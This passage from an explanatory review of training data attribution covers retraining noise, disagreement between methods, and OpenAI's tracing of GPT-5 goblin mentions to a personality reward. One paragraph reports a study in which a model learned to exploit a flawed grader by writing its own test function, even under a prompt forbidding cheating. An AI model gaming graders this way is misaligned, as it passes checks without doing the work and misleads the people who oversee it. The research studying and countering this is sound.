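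Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect as a straight line. This error grew with the size of the training steps and the number of steps after the example. With the largest steps tested, the corrected correlation for Llama was only 0.28. Tracing facts that a model learned early in pre-training is therefore likely to be hard, since hundreds of thousands of steps may follow. MAGIC avoids the first error because it uses the actual optimiser, but it also assumes a straight line. Deng and colleagues did not include it in their analysis.

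### How noisy the retraining checks are

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by retraining, but the retrained models vary too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much this lowers the linear datamodelling score. Let λ be the variance that comes from random training choices, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of data. If researchers average *R* runs for each version of the data, then

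measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Vary and colleagues measured λ in three standard tests, where each model is retrained on a random half of the data. Putting the typical values they found into the formula gives the highest correlation that even a perfect method could be expected to reach.

| Test | λ | Limit with one run | Limit with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
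| BERT on matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.4 on the image test could therefore come from an excellent method or a mediocre one, depending on how many runs the researchers averaged. The problem would be far worse in a test that removed a single document, because the effect of the removal would be tiny while the random variation stayed the same. MAGIC's tests avoid this problem by fixing the random choices, which makes λ practically zero. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from tests that let the random choices vary.

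Averaging more runs reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the random variation from as few as two runs for each version of the data, and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings. It makes a method's score more accurate but can't show whether one particular document caused one particular answer.

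### Whether the methods agree

One might trust a result more if several methods picked out the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods belonged to four families, which used gradients, the model's hidden states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Each method scored 1,000 training documents.

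Rankings from different families had little in common, and this held for models of different makes and sizes. Agreement was higher within families, though often only moderate. Another test measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and similar meaning.

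Even these figures may overstate the agreement between the two methods. The test fits a separate rule for each query, so its accuracy can be high even when one method ranks the documents in the reverse order of the other.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so the low agreement between their methods does not show which method is wrong. The methods also measure different things, such as shared wording and the estimated effect of training. Agreement would also be weak evidence of accuracy, because related methods may make the same mistakes.

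The result matters for researchers who use a quick search to shorten the list before calculating gradients, as Grosse and colleagues sometimes did. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a filter from the same family as the main method.

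## How OpenAI traced the goblins in its GPT-5 models

A developer with complete records can sometimes find a cause by making simpler comparisons instead of using attribution methods. OpenAI did this after its GPT-5 models, which run ChatGPT, began to mention goblins and gremlins in answers about other things. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward the company used in reinforcement learning to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

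### From two words to one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that something about the new model was responsible, but OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming, and it thinks the habit may have started earlier.

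The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the mentions clustered in responses to users who chose the "Nerdy" personality. For these users, the model received a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

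OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This argument is reasonable, but the uneven spread is fairly weak evidence on its own. A model that had picked up fashionable goblin jokes from the web would also use them most when told to be playful. The prompt might have led the model to mention goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often.

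### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

This is much stronger evidence than the clustering. Both outputs answered the same task, so an interest in fantasy games among Nerdy users can't explain the difference in score. The reward also explains why the habit grew, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. A playful prompt alone doesn't explain that growth.

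The 76.2% is a share of datasets, however, and does not measure how large the differences in score were. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the same output again would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The reward could be the cause either way, because rewarding playful writing would also have made goblins more common if playful writing tended to contain them.

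### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. The company therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For instance, if they had tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, they would have roughly tripled without it too, from 0.05% to 0.15%.

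The prompt's wording can't explain a rise in outputs written without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. But outputs with and without the prompt would also show a parallel rise if a second cause affected both, such as another reward that scored mentions of creatures slightly higher. OpenAI's comparison of rewards is evidence against this, though the company published no comparable figures for the other rewards.

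Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of transfer under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. One answered a question about the time in Perth with ancient goblin wisdom. Every training example in a run had the same system prompt, and they then tested the model with other prompts. One of the system prompts used in training was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

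After training with that sentence as the prompt, the model mentioned goblins mostly when given the same prompt, about 62 percentage points more often than with other prompts. The result changed if the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention goblins, averaged over three personas.

| Goblin training | With the persona's prompt | With other prompts |
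|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With the persona's prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then with the persona's | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Much of the 68.0% comes from the first stage, which had already produced 46.4%. Persona training after that stage still added about 22 points elsewhere, although it added almost nothing there when used alone.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. They argue that a habit spreads when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average hidden states with and without the prompt on 10,000 web texts. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, habits learned further from the default spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.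 But closeness is a poor guide to how far the goblin habit spreads. When the researchers first trained a model to respond under the Nerdy sentence as it would without a prompt, the gap for goblins narrowed only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

The experiment suggests that the effect of Nerdy training might have spread only because the model already had some tendency to mention goblins. It does not fully reproduce OpenAI's case, because the small models learned from finished examples instead of a reward. In a separate test with a reward, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted a test function written by the model. The model had never exploited this flaw before training. Afterwards it did so in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. So a habit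 learned from a reward under one prompt can spread to other prompts, even one that forbids it.

The same test included an intervention that OpenAI's account lacks. The researchers kept the flawed reward but penalised the model whenever its behaviour without a system prompt drifted from what it had been before training. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains.

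### Outputs that become training data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. Mentions would have fallen at least somewhat whatever the cause, because that personality had produced two thirds of them. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for fine-tuning. Training on those examples makes a model more likely to mention goblins, even in settings where nobody rewarded them.

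A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search showed that the data contained examples that could feed the loop, but, as with OLMoTrace's matches, it did not show how much those examples changed the model. In Zhao and colleagues' first row, ordinary fine-tuning on goblin answers without a system prompt was enough to spread the habit widely, which makes the explanation more plausible.

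GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only suppress the behaviour. In Codex, OpenAI instructed the model not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's question (Willison, 2026). For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words.

The direct test would be to take one model from before the Nerdy training, continue its training with and without the reward, and count the mentions of goblins in each version's outputs. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Its repair doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because the company changed the reward and the data together. The reward very likely contributed, given how well the evidence fits, but we can only infer how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reward, how much from recycled outputs and how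 much from something else.

### What it means to remove one output

Suppose OpenAI wanted to know how much a single rewarded mention of a goblin had contributed. Most attribution methods, including those that follow one training run step by step, estimate what would have happened without that example if all the others had stayed the same. In reinforcement learning, removing one example would change the later ones, because the model writes them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore distinguishes the effect of removing an example when the later data are kept as they were, which Rege calls replay, from the effect when the changed model produces new data.

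For example, a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and a reward for one of those answers raises the rate to 2%. Of its next 1,000 answers, 20 mention goblins, and the reward for each of them raises the rate by another 0.1 percentage points.

| | Rate after the first answer | Later answers with goblins | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 2% | 20 | 4% |
| First reward removed, later answers kept | 1% | 20 | 3% |
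| First reward removed, new answers written | 1% | about 10 | about 2% |

Replay attributes one percentage point of the final rate to the first reward. If the model writes new answers instead, the first reward accounts for two points, because it also caused about half of the later goblins. A method such as MAGIC would give the one-point figure, which is correct for replay, but a developer who wants to know how the habit formed needs the two-point figure.

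The two answers can have opposite signs, as Rege proves for a simple learner that chooses twice between two options. An experience may look harmful when the later data stay fixed, even though it led the learner to better data. Rege also proves that replay can't, in general, determine an experience's full effect, even if we know how the learner would respond to every possible sequence of later data. We would also need to know how changing the experience affects which sequence occurs.

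Reweighting the recorded data can get around this problem if the learner influences later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. In the example, each later goblin would count half as much, because a model at 1% writes goblins half as often as a model at 2%. This might work within a single run of reinforcement learning on fixed tasks, because the developer can calculate each answer's probability. It would be much harder across generations of models, where staff decide which outputs to reuse and users change what they ask.

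Replay is also a good approximation when each training step is small enough. Rege's proof requires all the learner's choices to have probabilities well away from zero and one, a condition that is hard to meet for a word as rare as "goblin". Rege proved these results for simple learners and did not test them on language models, so the size of the gap in a case like OpenAI's is unknown.

The missing control is a model retrained without the Nerdy reward. If OpenAI fine-tuned that model on the old outputs, the goblins in those outputs would still be in its training data. For a fair comparison, the model would have to generate its own outputs for fine-tuning.

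### Why a wrong birthplace would be harder

Several things made the goblins unusually easy to trace. OpenAI could count them by searching for a word. The increase came soon after a particular release. Most of the mentions were labelled with the Nerdy setting, so the investigators knew where to look. The company had also kept the outputs from training and their rewards, so it could compare alternative outputs for the same task. Even so, it found the cause only several months after its first check.

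An outsider had none of those records. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of tests in which basic single-turn questions did not bring out the habit, although it did appear in traffic on LM Arena, a site where people compare models. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times in ten, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. Because that question asks for a creature, it is a poor test of whether goblins turn up in answers about something else.

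If a model wrongly says that Ilse Korvath was born in Vienna, counting the word "Vienna" won't help, because most uses of it are correct. The error may not have begun with a particular release or cluster in a particular setting. The reinforcement learning logs may not contain a single question about Korvath, in which case a developer can't compare the rewards for right and wrong answers. Other side effects of rewards may be just as hard to find. The LessWrong essay *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that most would not involve one searchable noun, and might instead be small changes in how often a model uses a tool or how confident it sounds. The essay also claims that such side effects are probably much more common than the ones people notice, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements.

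The goblins also fit badly into the three explanations. Missing data is the least likely, since the model didn't lack any knowledge that more text about goblins would have supplied. Memorisation fits a little better for GPT-5.5, because removing the recycled examples might have reduced the habit, but the model was putting goblins into new sentences rather than reproducing old ones. Failed generalisation usually means that a model did not apply a lesson to new cases, whereas this model applied a lesson from the Nerdy personality to conversations where it did not belong. That lesson came from a reward, the part of training that Sutskever had suspected of causing the alternating bugs.
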